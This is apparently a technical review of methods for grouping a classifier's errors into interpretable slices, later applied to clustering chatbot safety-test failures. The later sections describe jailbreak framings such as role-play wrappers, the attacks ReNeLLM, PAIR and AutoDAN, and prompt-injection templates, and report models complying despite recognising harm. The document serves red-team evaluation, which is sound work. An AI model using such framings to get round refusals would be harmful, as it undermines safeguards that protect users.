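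d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, also use the classifier's final layer but don't divide up all the data. Their method looks for one round region where the average loss is as high as possible. Each example gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where xᵢ is its representation, μ is the centre of the spotlight, and τ sets how narrow the spotlight is. An example at the centre has weight 1, and one far enough away has weight 0. The method moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to the condition that the weights add up to at least a chosen size S. Without that condition, the best spotlight would shrink to the single worst example.

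The method finds further regions by reducing the loss of the examples it has already covered and searching again. On a set of face images, successive spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, and shadowed or partly hidden faces, among others. The images in each of GEORGE's three worst clusters shared a label but little else. d'Eon and colleagues made this comparison by looking at the images, so it is weaker evidence than a test with planted slices.

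They also tried the method on text, using a classifier that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. One spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative because it had been trained only on English. Another picked out reviews that mention customer service, such as product returns. These patterns were hard to see by reading the reviews, so the team compared word frequencies.

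The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled. One called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of 4 or 5 stars. Scattered labelling mistakes like this can fill a list of the worst errors without dominating any region of the representation space, which is a good reason to search for regions. But searching for regions doesn't help when labelling mistakes are concentrated on one kind of example, such as a judge's false alarms on crime stories.

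### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

Plumb and colleagues noticed that few methods cluster in very few dimensions, although clustering is generally easier there. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes the classifier's final-layer activations for all the images of one class and reduces each image's activations to a point in two dimensions. It does this with scvis, an algorithm biologists use to identify cell types, which can also involve finding small groups in data with many dimensions. PlaneSpot then rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1.

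Next, PlaneSpot adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. All these images belong to that class, so low confidence indicates a mistake or a near miss. It then groups the images by fitting a mixture model to the three coordinates, and ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group with 20 errors among 25 images scores 0.8 × 20 = 16, ahead of a group with 50 errors among 250 images, which scores 0.2 × 50 = 10.

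PlaneSpot is similar to the simple design that failed for Domino, that of adding a single error value to a long embedding. PlaneSpot probably works because it adds its confidence coordinate to only two others. On 20 models with planted slices, its discovery rate was 57% without the confidence coordinate, 95% with the coordinate weighted at w = 0.025, and 87% or 88% with larger weights.

Using few dimensions also helped. On 50 other models, the discovery rate was 85% with a two-dimensional map and 86% with four dimensions, but 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. The algorithm used to draw the map mattered too. On everyday photographs, PlaneSpot covered 48% of the planted slices with scvis and 33% with PCA.

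PlaneSpot's main weakness is that it merges slices. When it missed a planted slice in the artificial images, on average 57% of that slice's images were in a group that combined several true slices. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps of the ten models where this was worst, and in eight of them the slices were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering had joined slices that the map kept separate. Because the map has only two dimensions, a person can look at it and might separate the slices better than the algorithm does.

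The designs compare as follows:

| Method | Image representation | Dimension reduction | Grouping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Autoencoder | None | Regression that predicts the classifier's residual |
| GEORGE | Classifier's final layer | UMAP | Clustering within each class |
| Spotlight | Classifier's final layer | None | Round region with the highest average loss |
| Barlow | Separate robust network | 20 features most informative about failure | Decision tree |
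| Domino | CLIP or a medical equivalent | PCA to 128 dimensions | Mixture model over embedding, label and prediction |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's final layer | scvis to 2 dimensions | Mixture model over map position and confidence |

### Which embedding works best

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping Domino's mixture model fixed. They tested each embedding on many settings with planted slices and scored the results by precision-at-10.

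Some tests used synthetic models instead of neural networks. For everyday images, the researchers drew predictions at random so that 40% were correct inside the planted slice and 75% were correct outside it. The errors outside the slice followed no pattern, so a method couldn't lose points for finding another real weakness. CLIP had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.570 on these tests, 9 percentage points above BiT, a large network trained on images alone, and 23 points above a network with random weights.

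The results were different for classifiers that had actually been trained. CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. So most of the benefit came from a good outside embedding, and there is no sign that training on text as well as images improved the grouping of everyday photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues overstate these results in their walkthrough when they claim that embeddings trained with text win by at least 9 points. The better reason to prefer CLIP to BiT is that it can also help describe the groups in words.

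Text seemed to help more with medical data, but the comparison is harder to interpret. On chest X-rays with synthetic models, the best embedding trained with text scored 0.765, against 0.695 for BiT. That embedding was trained on other X-rays from the same collection, so the gain could come from either the X-rays or the text. On EEG recordings, the embedding trained with text scored 0.697 and the one trained without it scored 0.532. The EEG comparison covered only 30 settings, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

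The classifier's own activations came much closer to CLIP on correlation slices. On X-rays, they were competitive on these slices with the embeddings trained with text, but did worst of all on rare and noisy-label slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the plausible explanation that a classifier that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent the drains somewhere in its activations, while one that has seen very few dolphins may have no feature that sets dolphins apart.

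Earlier results from GEORGE partly fit this explanation. Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's activations with BiT embeddings. The biggest improvement was on celebrity photographs, where a classifier that detects blond hair did badly on blond men. BiT raised the share of images showing blond men in the best cluster from 14% to 93%. On the three other datasets, GEORGE did better with the classifier's activations. The explanation works well for one of those datasets, which shows birds against land or water, because the classifier clearly relies on the background. Blond men are harder to categorize. They are a rare slice, since they make up only 6% of the blond people, but they would also be a correlation slice if the classifier associates blond hair with women. The causes can overlap, and someone looking at the result may not be able to tell which one is responsible.

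The kind of image also matters. When Plumb and colleagues ran Domino on their artificial images of squares, circles and text, it covered 64% of the planted slices using CLIP and 80% using the classifier's own activations. CLIP may have done worse because the artificial images look little like the photographs it was trained on.

### Which grouping rule works best

In a second comparison, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested five grouping methods on the same embeddings, which were trained with text. The methods were Domino's mixture model, GEORGE, Multiaccuracy, Spotlight, and a baseline that splits the data into the cells of the confusion matrix.

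On rare and noisy-label slices in everyday images, the mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639. This was 105% higher than the next best method, GEORGE, which must have scored about 0.31. The researchers think the mixture model did better because it treats the true label and the prediction as separate variables, so each group tends to contain one type of error.

The comparison isolates the grouping rule, but it doesn't show how well the rival methods work as designed. GEORGE and Spotlight normally use the classifier's activations, and Multiaccuracy uses an autoencoder. The researchers also ran Spotlight for 1,000 optimisation steps, the default in its code, although d'Eon and colleagues describe using 5,000. A better setup might have narrowed the gap.

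On correlation slices in everyday images, the confusion matrix beat the mixture model, even though it doesn't use the images and takes almost no time to compute. This is probably because one strong misleading cue can account for most of the errors in a cell of the matrix. Suppose a necktie detector is run on photos of 1,000 people without ties, 50 of whom wear glasses. It wrongly detects a tie on half of the people with glasses and on 1% of the others. That makes 25 false alarms on people with glasses and about 10 on everybody else, so roughly 70% of them belong to the slice. Someone who looked through the false alarms would soon notice the glasses, and an algorithm that divided them further could only make the groups smaller.

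Suppose instead that the slice is rare, with 30 dolphins among 1,000 photographs of marine mammals. If the classifier misses half the dolphins and 10% of the other animals, dolphins account for 15 of its 112 misses, or 13%. The confusion matrix does not separate them from the other misses, so a slice discovery method needs the embedding to find them.

### Choosing a method without knowing the cause

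Based on these experiments, someone who already knows why a classifier fails can choose a method fairly easily. If the classifier relies on a misleading cue, its own activations are a reasonable representation and the confusion matrix may be enough. If the slice is rare or has bad training labels, an outside embedding and a mixture model are a better choice. But people use slice discovery because they don't know why the classifier fails, so they can't tell which method is best until they have found the slice.

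A method's settings also affect which weaknesses it finds. Plumb and colleagues found that two minimum sizes for Spotlight gave almost the same average discovery rate but differed considerably on broad and narrow slices. A classifier can have both kinds of slice, so there may be no single setting that finds all its weaknesses.

It makes sense to run more than one method. Splitting the errors by the confusion matrix takes almost no work and should come first. For a chatbot, the same split separates the harmful requests it answered from the harmless ones it refused. After that, a user can run a mixture model with at least two representations and several values of γ, and read the groups each run produces. Even if none of these methods finds a problem, that is only weak evidence that the classifier has no hidden weaknesses. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, it did best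 overall but still missed over 60% of the slices.

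## Choosing what safety prompts are grouped by

Image classifiers often fail on pictures that show a particular thing, such as car interiors, and an embedding like CLIP puts pictures of the same thing close together. A chatbot may fail because of something other than a prompt's subject, such as its framing (how the user presents the request, for instance as part of a story), language, length or position in a conversation. If a text embedding places prompts mainly by subject, clustering will group the failures by subject and hide these other causes.

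### Five topics and four framings

Suppose a team tests a chatbot on harmful requests about five topics: weapons, drugs, fraud, self-harm and hacking. It writes the requests in four framings: a direct question, a translation exercise, a school assignment and a role-play. Each combination of topic and framing has 250 prompts, for a total of 5,000. The model fails on 4% of the prompts in the first three framings and on 40% of the role-play prompts, whatever the topic.

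| Group | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one topic | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |
| Direct question, translation exercise or school assignment (each) | 1,250 | 50 | 4% |
| Role-play | 1,250 | 500 | 40% |

Grouping the prompts by framing makes the model's weakness obvious. If the team groups them by topic instead, all five groups fail 13% of the time, the same rate as the whole dataset, and the team will conclude that the model has no particular weakness.

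A method that also uses the verdicts, as Domino does, would work better than plain clustering. It could separate the 130 failures about weapons from the 870 passes, and someone reading the failures would probably notice that 100 of them (77%) use role-play. If role-play made up 2% of the prompts instead of 25%, that share would fall to 17%, and role-play would be hard to spot, like any rare slice.

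A weakness can also depend on topic and framing together. Suppose a model fails on 40% of role-play prompts about weapons and 4% of everything else, which works out to 13% of all weapons prompts and 11% of all role-play prompts. Grouping by topic or framing alone would hint at the problem but make it look milder and broader than it is.

A team that wrote its own prompts already knows how each one is framed and can count the failures for each framing. Language, length and position in a conversation are also easy to record. Grouping by framing is harder when the prompts come from users or red-teamers, who may use framings that nobody has listed.

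### What text embeddings put together

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, temporal framing and writing style, and tried to cluster them by each property in turn. Both ordinary embeddings and an embedding model that accepts instructions about what to focus on produced topic clusters.

The same thing happened with 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about time and distance, money or counting objects. When the researchers told the instruction-following model to represent each solution's style of reasoning instead, it produced almost the same three groups. These results may not carry over to safety prompts, and a newer embedding model might follow the instruction better, but a tester shouldn't assume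 that telling a model to represent framing will make it group prompts that way.

*SoK* (2026) examines how templates for prompt injection cluster. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. Within a single benchmark, two templates that used the same set of techniques were in the same cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates that used different sets. Across benchmarks, templates with identical techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for randomly chosen pairs. The clusters reflected each benchmark's wording much more than the attack technique. A team that pools prompts from several sources may therefore get clusters that match the sources, and a source with harder prompts will look like a failure category.

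Clusters can form around features even more superficial than topics. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes an attempt to cluster texts about health care policy. The groups formed around the names of drug companies and ministries instead of arguments.

The length of the framing matters too, at least for simple embeddings. Some of these average one vector per token (a word or part of a word). If a framing has w tokens with average vector W, and the request inside it has r tokens with average vector R, the whole prompt's embedding is

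(w × W + r × R) / (w + r)

If a 300-token role-play template surrounds a 20-token request, changing the request moves the embedding by only 20/320, or a sixteenth, of the difference between the old and new requests' vectors. Prompts that share the template will therefore cluster together whatever the request. When the framing is one short sentence, the request usually has more influence. In modern embedding models, words affect one another's vectors, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that clustering will find copied jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) more easily than a framing that each user words differently.

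*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tests a jailbreak detector that works on averaged vectors of this kind, and finds that the detector gives the words of a role-play template less weight than the harmful request inside. The detector learned to discount the template because its developers trained it to recognise harm. A clustering algorithm has no such training, so the finding doesn't show that clustering would also discount the template.

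Embeddings do contain information about style. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), clusters predicted the sentiment of a text reasonably well when there were many of them. They predicted its author or topic only if the researchers had formed the clusters on texts that differed mainly in author or topic. So the features that clusters capture depend on what varies in the data. A tester can therefore cluster the prompts of one topic at a time, so that the remaining differences are more likely to be in framing.

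There is also a theoretical reason to expect clusters of embeddings to follow topics. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) analyses a model in which every document is a mixture of hidden topics, and shows that documents in the same cluster then have similar mixtures. The result assumes that topics generate the text. But a "topic" in such a model is a pattern of word use, so a framing with its own vocabulary, such as fantasy role-play, could count as one.

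Safety researchers have commonly used general embeddings to group prompts. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) sorted prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset into four clusters with a small sentence-embedding model, then named the clusters by reading the prompts. *PsychoSafe* embedded and clustered the risk labels of 16 safety benchmarks, then selected five domains: self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. Topics suited that project, whose goal was to match each kind of request with a helpful refusal, because a person asking about suicide needs different help from one asking about weapons. Topics are less suitable for finding out why a model failed.

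### Choosing which features count

Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a concept a person can name, and another language model writes a short description of each. The researchers ran every text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which features appeared. The reader doesn't have to be the model under test, so the method works even for a chatbot whose internals aren't public.

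To group the maths solutions by style, they kept only the 500 features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning". They then measured the similarity of two texts by the number of features both had, divided by the number that at least one had. This produced one group of solutions that used words like "first" and "then", another that used logical connectors like "so" and "since", and a third that went straight to the calculation.

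The boundaries between these groups were somewhat unclear. A language model that saw only the group descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of each group's solutions to the right group. For groups made from ordinary embeddings, the range was 42% to 98%, so the clearest topic groups were much easier to recognise than any of the style groups.

A safety tester could keep features related to role-play, fiction or persuasion in the same way. But the tester has to name the kind of feature first, so this method is better for checking a suspicion than for discovering a framing nobody has thought of. The autoencoder also had 65,536 features but only 61,521 published descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because the company that made it removed many harmful features. The gap probably matters more for sorting prompts by type of harm than by framing. The tool also accepted at most 2,048 tokens,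 which rules out long conversations.

### Grouping errors that have the same cause

A more ambitious approach is to group errors directly by cause. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) define a group as coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", not if they fit one concept a person can understand. They look for the reason in the training data, and their method, InfEmbed, groups two errors together if the same training examples pushed the model towards both.

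In principle, anyone could measure the effect of a training example by removing it, retraining the model and seeing what changes. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so InfEmbed uses an influence function, which estimates the effect from derivatives:

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z′ is a training example, z is a test example and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. Up to a constant, I estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z′ had been left out of training. A negative value means that the model would have done better on z without z′.

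Every test example then has a list of influences as long as the training set. InfEmbed compresses each list to about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of a training example's numbers and a test example's numbers approximates the training example's influence on the test example. It clusters the test examples by these numbers with ordinary K-means. Wang and colleagues prove that two examples with similar compressed lists also have similar full lists.

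It is easier to see what the method does if only the classifier's last layer counts. The similarity between two examples is then roughly

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

where y is the true label written as ones and zeros, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the final-layer representation. Suppose a car detector gives two photographs of cars only a 10% chance of being cars. For both, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor is 1.62. If one of the photographs is instead a false alarm with the same confidence, the factor is −1.62. If it is a car that the detector recognised with 98% confidence, the factor is only 0.036. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate missed cars, false alarms and correct answers on its own, without a setting like Domino's γ that users have to tune.

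Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on planted slices in everyday images, medical images and medical time series, each with three causes of failure. InfEmbed had the higher precision-at-10 in eight of the nine comparisons, and the gap was largest for rare slices in everyday images (0.65 against 0.40). On artificial images of simple shapes, InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (91% against 85%), but a larger share of the groups it returned were spurious (15% against 7%).

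A group with a single cause can look incoherent. For example, in a test on everyday photographs, InfEmbed grouped vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training examples that most hurt the model's predictions on this group all contained a clock hand, which looks a bit like a thin snake. An embedding that places images by subject would have separated the snakes from the clocks.

The researchers also tried a text classifier that sorts news articles into four sections. Nine of their 25 clusters had accuracy of 10% or less and together contained roughly nine tenths of the classifier's 475 errors. One held 45 business stories that the classifier had called world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another held 139 articles about technology companies that the classifier had called business, though most were labelled "science and technology". Some of those labels may be wrong.

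InfEmbed is hard to apply to a chatbot. It needs the model's gradients, which a hosted chatbot's users can't get, and at least a sample of the training data, which developers rarely publish. It also needs a correct answer to compute the loss. A safety tester would have to pick a target response, such as a refusal, and the groups might depend on that choice. Even for an image classifier, Wang and colleagues sometimes used only the last few layers, with 8.9 million parameters, to save computation. Somebody still has to look at the harmful training examples and work out what they have in common.

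### Recognising harm and refusing

Someone who has the model's weights but not its training data can examine its activations as it reads a prompt. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) use activations to separate the step of recognising a harmful request from the step of turning that recognition into a refusal. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other parts of the text, followed by an MLP, which processes each position separately. Across 18 open-weight chat models and their untuned versions, early attention contributed most to distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the chat models, late MLPs did most to push towards refusal.

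The researchers give each prompt two scores. The recognition score P comes from simple linear classifiers, trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the output of the attention parts, and averaged over several layers. For the refusal score D, they take the point just before the answer begins and calculate

R = log [P(refusal words) / P(compliance words)]

(where P(·) means probability, not the recognition score). D is the average amount by which the MLPs in selected layers raise R.

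Harmless prompts that a model answers normally score low on both recognition and refusal, and harmful prompts that it refuses score high on both. Among jailbreaks, ReNeLLM, which wraps a harmful request in another task, had the lowest recognition scores on the three models compared, with fairly low refusal scores and the highest success rate. Prompts from two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, had higher recognition scores but still did little to push the models towards refusal. Harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused scored higher on recognition than harmless prompts they answered. In one test set where the researchers compared them with harmful prompts, they still scored lower.

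That distinction is useful to a developer, because a model that doesn't recognise a wrapped request may need different training from one that recognises it and complies anyway. Mao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 usually identified the risk before giving an unsafe answer, which suggests that the second problem is common in at least some models.

Weng and colleagues tested the scores by using them to choose whether to give a prompt a reminder about safety, one about helpfulness, both, or neither. They averaged the error rates on three sets of prompts: jailbreaks that had worked before, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that the models had refused before. The average was 61.6% with no reminders, 38.1% when they chose reminders using only recognition features, 35.0% with only refusal features, and 30.3% with both. So the two scores contain different information. The rates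 are high because two of the three sets consist of prompts the models had already got wrong.

The researchers in this study plotted average scores for attacks they already knew, and didn't use the scores to discover groups. Two scores are also too few to distinguish many kinds of prompt, so a tester would probably use them to split failures into broad types and then look for framings within each type.

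Activations can isolate the framing in another way. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) takes a model's activations on a jailbreak and subtracts its activations on the plain version of the same request. If the activations are roughly a part for the topic plus a part for the framing, the topic cancels:

(topic + framing) − topic = framing

The subtraction would group the role-play prompts about weapons and fraud together in the invented example. In the experiment, the differences clustered by type of jailbreak, even for an attack that appends a different string of meaningless characters to each request. But two jailbreaks in the same cluster may not necessarily work by the same process, according to the paper. The subtraction also requires a plain version of every prompt, which is easy to get if the testers added the framing themselves. For other prompts, a person or a language model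 would have to remove the framing.

### Describing the failure before grouping it

A tester who sees only prompts and responses can ask a language model to describe what went wrong in each case without the details of the subject, and then group the descriptions. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, give an example from an AI agent that operates apps. The agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, but missed one because it looked only at the first page of results. Later it had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, and accepted only two of the ten for the same reason. Their system grouped both failures under "incomplete paginated search". An embedding of the two tasks would probably have separated them, because music and payments are such different topics.

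In this system, a language model reads the task, the record of what the agent did and the feedback, then assigns the failure to an existing category, creates a new one or refines an old one. Yuan and Qian use the categories to write new training tasks and improve the agent's instructions. Across eight benchmarks, the average score was 16.5 points higher than with the original instructions. That gain comes from the whole system, so it is little evidence of whether the categories are correct.

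In these cases, the record of actions made the cause easy to see. A chatbot's refusal or compliance often leaves no such record, so the description may be only a plausible guess.

Other researchers write a description of each item and then embed the description. *Media Framing through the Lens of Event-Centric Narratives* (2024) uses a language model to turn each chain of events in a news article into a short sentence, then clusters the embeddings of those sentences. For safety prompts, the sentence could be "asks for dangerous instructions through a fictional character", with no mention of weapons or drugs. The model that writes the sentences should describe the prompts that passed as well as those that failed. It should be given only the prompts, because it may describe the failed ones differently if it is told which they are.

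Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a larger scale in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. A language model compares a wrong answer with the reference answer and correct answers from other models, identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. Language models then merge the labels into categories. The researchers sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and got 17 categories, such as "logical reasoning error" and "missing required element".

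Some of their results support the idea that a task's subject is a poor guide to why models fail. On three benchmarks meant to be hard because of the reasoning they require, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. In those cases, the models miscounted, miscalculated or left something out.

The categories covered 95.2% of the failures. In a separate accuracy check, a language model chose the assigned category over a random other one 92% of the time. That test is fairly easy, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Most of the categories are about ability, and only "Inappropriate refusal" clearly corresponds to a safety failure.

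Grouping by mechanism also prevents the tester from measuring underperformance directly. *ErrorMap* uses only failures, and a group defined as "answers with a calculation error" has a failure rate of 100% by definition. To measure underperformance, the tester has to translate the mechanism into a property that prompts can have whether the model passes or fails. For example, the tester could replace "incomplete paginated search" with "tasks whose results fill more than one page" and count how often the agent succeeds on those tasks.

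*ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to look for failures and groups the failures it finds. It reports higher error rates than two earlier methods on five datasets, with fewer failures left ungrouped and groups closer in size. The higher error rate means that it is better at finding failures, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in general. Groups of similar size aren't necessarily more accurate, because a model may have one large weakness and several small ones.

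### Grouping by which models fail

*FailureScope* groups tasks by which models fail on them, rather than by topic or a guess about mechanism. Suppose models A and B fail on role-play prompts, while B and C fail on prompts in Swahili. The two kinds of prompt then have different patterns of failure, even if they cover the same topics.

The study took 2,664 tasks in maths, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions, with results for 18 models. It kept the 1,253 tasks on which at least one of four frontier models failed. Each task got a text embedding and a list of 18 results, one per model, both scaled to the same length and joined together:

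z = [α × text embedding, (1 − α) × list of results]

The author set α to 0.1. In squared distances, this gives the text a weight of 0.01 and the results a weight of 0.81, so the pattern of failures in the results counts 81 times as much as the text. This produced 25 clusters and left out 3% of the tasks. Using the text embedding alone produced 15 clusters and left out 45%, and only 40% of those clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks.

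The silhouette score of 0.119 means the clusters overlap heavily. The author defends it with a permutation test, which keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles each model's results among the tasks and recalculates the score. The test used a rerun that gave 23 clusters and a score of 0.140. The average after shuffling was −0.085, and none of 1,000 shuffles reached 0.140.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The algorithm fitted the clusters to the real results, so they would fit shuffled results worse even if the real ones were pure noise. A fair test would cluster the data again after every shuffle, but the author decided against this because of the cost.

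In a more informative, practical test, the author left out one model at a time, built clusters from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters from the left-out model's weakest to its strongest. Kendall's τ measures how well this ranking matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 250 tasks | 500 tasks |
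|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Spread over the benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Where the outcome was most uncertain | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Spread over the clusters | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With 50 tasks, choosing by cluster scored 0.81, against 0.34 for random choice. But spreading the tasks over the benchmarks scored 0.64, and did slightly better than choosing by cluster from 100 tasks onwards. Choosing by cluster also has an advantage here because the test is to rank those same clusters. Most safety testers can run far more than 50 prompts, so the benefit would matter mainly when people have to label every response by hand.

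The tasks measure ability, not safety, and some of the failures may not be real. By the paper's counts, all the frontier models failed on 356 of the 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. None of them can have scored above 29%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. In one cluster, about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed on 96% of the questions, while Llama-3 70B, a much older model, failed on 7%. The author scored the frontier models himself but took Llama's results from a public leaderboard. A scoring fault seems more likely than the older model doing that much better, and it would create clusters just as a biased judge does.

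Missing data may have shaped the clusters too. The leaderboard had no coding or instruction-following results for twelve of the models, so the author filled the gaps with each model's average. About half the hard tasks were of these two kinds, and at most six of the 18 results in each of their patterns are real.

The clusters were also hard to describe. Tasks that the same models fail need not have anything in common that a person can name. In a check on an earlier version with 15 clusters, a language model judged that only 54.7% of the sampled tasks fitted their cluster's label. The share was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters but 30% for parts of the largest cluster.

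*FailureScope* then applied the method to 363 multi-turn conversations with five models, without using text embeddings. It found six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.92. This much higher score is weak evidence of better clusters, because pass-or-fail results for five models allow only 32 patterns, so many conversations have identical ones and the clusters are bound to be tight. The largest cluster contained 162 conversations on which all five models failed. The paper describes these as mostly the longest ones, but the whole collection had only 96 conversations of that length, so they can make up at most 59% of the cluster. Since the clustering had no information about length, the result is still a hint that failures depended on how long a conversation was, whatever skill was being tested.

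This approach could suit safety prompts if the tester runs each prompt several times. If every role-play prompt in the invented example has a 40% chance of failing and every other prompt has a 4% chance, about 95% of the role-play prompts will fail at least twice in ten runs, compared with about 6% of the others. With one model, the approach only separates prompts that often fail from prompts that don't. Adding models can split the failures further if the models have different weaknesses.

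### Matching the representation to the access

| What the tester has | What to group by | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses from one model | Language, length and framing, using records, written descriptions or a reader model's features | A language model to write descriptions or read the prompts |
| Responses from several models | Which models fail, and how often | Repeated runs and reliable scoring |
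| The model's weights | Recognition and refusal scores, or differences in activations | Example prompts with known labels, or a plain version of each request |
| Weights and training data | Influence on each error | A target response and a lot of computation |

Most outside testers are in the first row. They can start by counting failures by every attribute they have recorded, which takes little work and would have solved the five-topic example immediately. To find framings they haven't recorded, they can have a language model describe how each prompt makes its request without naming the subject, then cluster those descriptions. Clustering the original prompts is also useful, because some weaknesses do concern a topic. Combining the two sets of groups can then reveal a weakness that depends on both framing and topic, such as role-play about weapons.

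A developer with full access should do the same before computing anything from the model's internals. If role-play turns out to be the weakness, the recognition score can help show whether the model fails to detect the harm in those prompts or detects it and complies anyway. Influence functions require the most computation, and make most sense for a failure that the developer can already reproduce and wants to trace to the training data.

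## Putting a group of failures into words

Domino groups the failures first and then looks for a phrase that describes each group. Some newer methods start with descriptions and then look for images that match them.

### Choosing a phrase from a list

Domino can describe a group because CLIP puts images and text in the same space. Domino also needs a list of candidate phrases, and Eyuboglu and colleagues built a different list for each kind of data. For everyday images, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the phrase "a photo of ...". For celebrity portraits, they wrote thirty templates with blanks, used a language model to fill the blanks in 100,000 ways, and kept the 10,000 phrases the model scored as most natural. For X-rays and EEG recordings, they used doctors' reports as the candidates.

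Domino then does the following for each group:

1. It averages the embeddings of the images in the group, giving more weight to images that belong to it more firmly.
2. It finds the commonest true label in the group and subtracts the average embedding of all images with that label.
3. It computes the dot product of the result with the embedding of every phrase on the list, and returns the phrase with the largest one.

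If s is the group's average, c is the class average and t is a phrase's embedding, the phrase's score is

t · (s − c) = t · s − t · c

The first term on the right measures how well the phrase fits the group, and the second measures how well it fits the class as a whole. Suppose a group consists of car interiors. The phrase "car" might score 0.28 with the group and 0.29 with all cars, while "dashboard" scores 0.25 and 0.18. Subtracting gives −0.01 for "car" and 0.07 for "dashboard", so Domino ranks "dashboard" higher. Without the subtraction, it would return "car", which is true of every image in the group but useless to someone debugging a car detector.

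For everyday images and portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues checked how often Domino ranked the planted slice's name, or a synonym from a standard dictionary database, highly.

| Cause of the weakness | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation slice | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy-label slice | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These results are good, since picking a phrase at random from a list of 10,000 would almost never succeed. They also depend on the grouping step, because even perfect captioning would fail if the group didn't contain the slice. But the planted slices came from existing labels and attributes, which tend to have short names, so the test doesn't show how Domino would do on a weakness that takes a whole sentence to describe.

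For medical data, the only evidence is examples. For a seizure detector that did badly on young patients, Domino returned fragments of neurologists' reports that mentioned the patient's young age. The X-ray examples include some wrong descriptions along with correct ones.

Domino can only return phrases from its list, and it may struggle with a group defined by something missing. If the group is images of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, subtracting the average embedding of collapsed-lung images should leave an embedding that points away from "chest drain". That phrase would then rank near the bottom, and no suitable phrase may rank near the top unless a report on the list mentions the absence of a drain.

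The returned phrase can also mislead. *CB-SLICE* gives the example of a group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men. Domino's captioning step described the group as "man", and another method, Bias-to-Text, described it as "native". The subtraction may have produced "man". If these women's CLIP embeddings were closer to those of men than the average woman's in the dataset, subtracting the average embedding for women would leave something close to "man". The phrase would then repeat the classifier's mistake without explaining it. This evidence comes from a few examples published by the developers of a rival method, so it doesn't show how often such descriptions are misleading.

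### Starting from the words

HiBug2 reverses Domino's order. It uses a vision-language model to tag each object with details such as its colour or whether something hides it, and then searches for combinations of tags where errors are common. Descriptions written before the search can apply to successes as well as failures, so it is easy to count how often the model being tested fails on images that fit them. LADDER also explains a classifier's errors in words, and Bias-to-Text does so with keywords.

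Tags have two drawbacks. The number of combinations grows very quickly, and a list of tags doesn't record how things relate to each other. "Bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" could describe a bicycle behind a person or a person behind a bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

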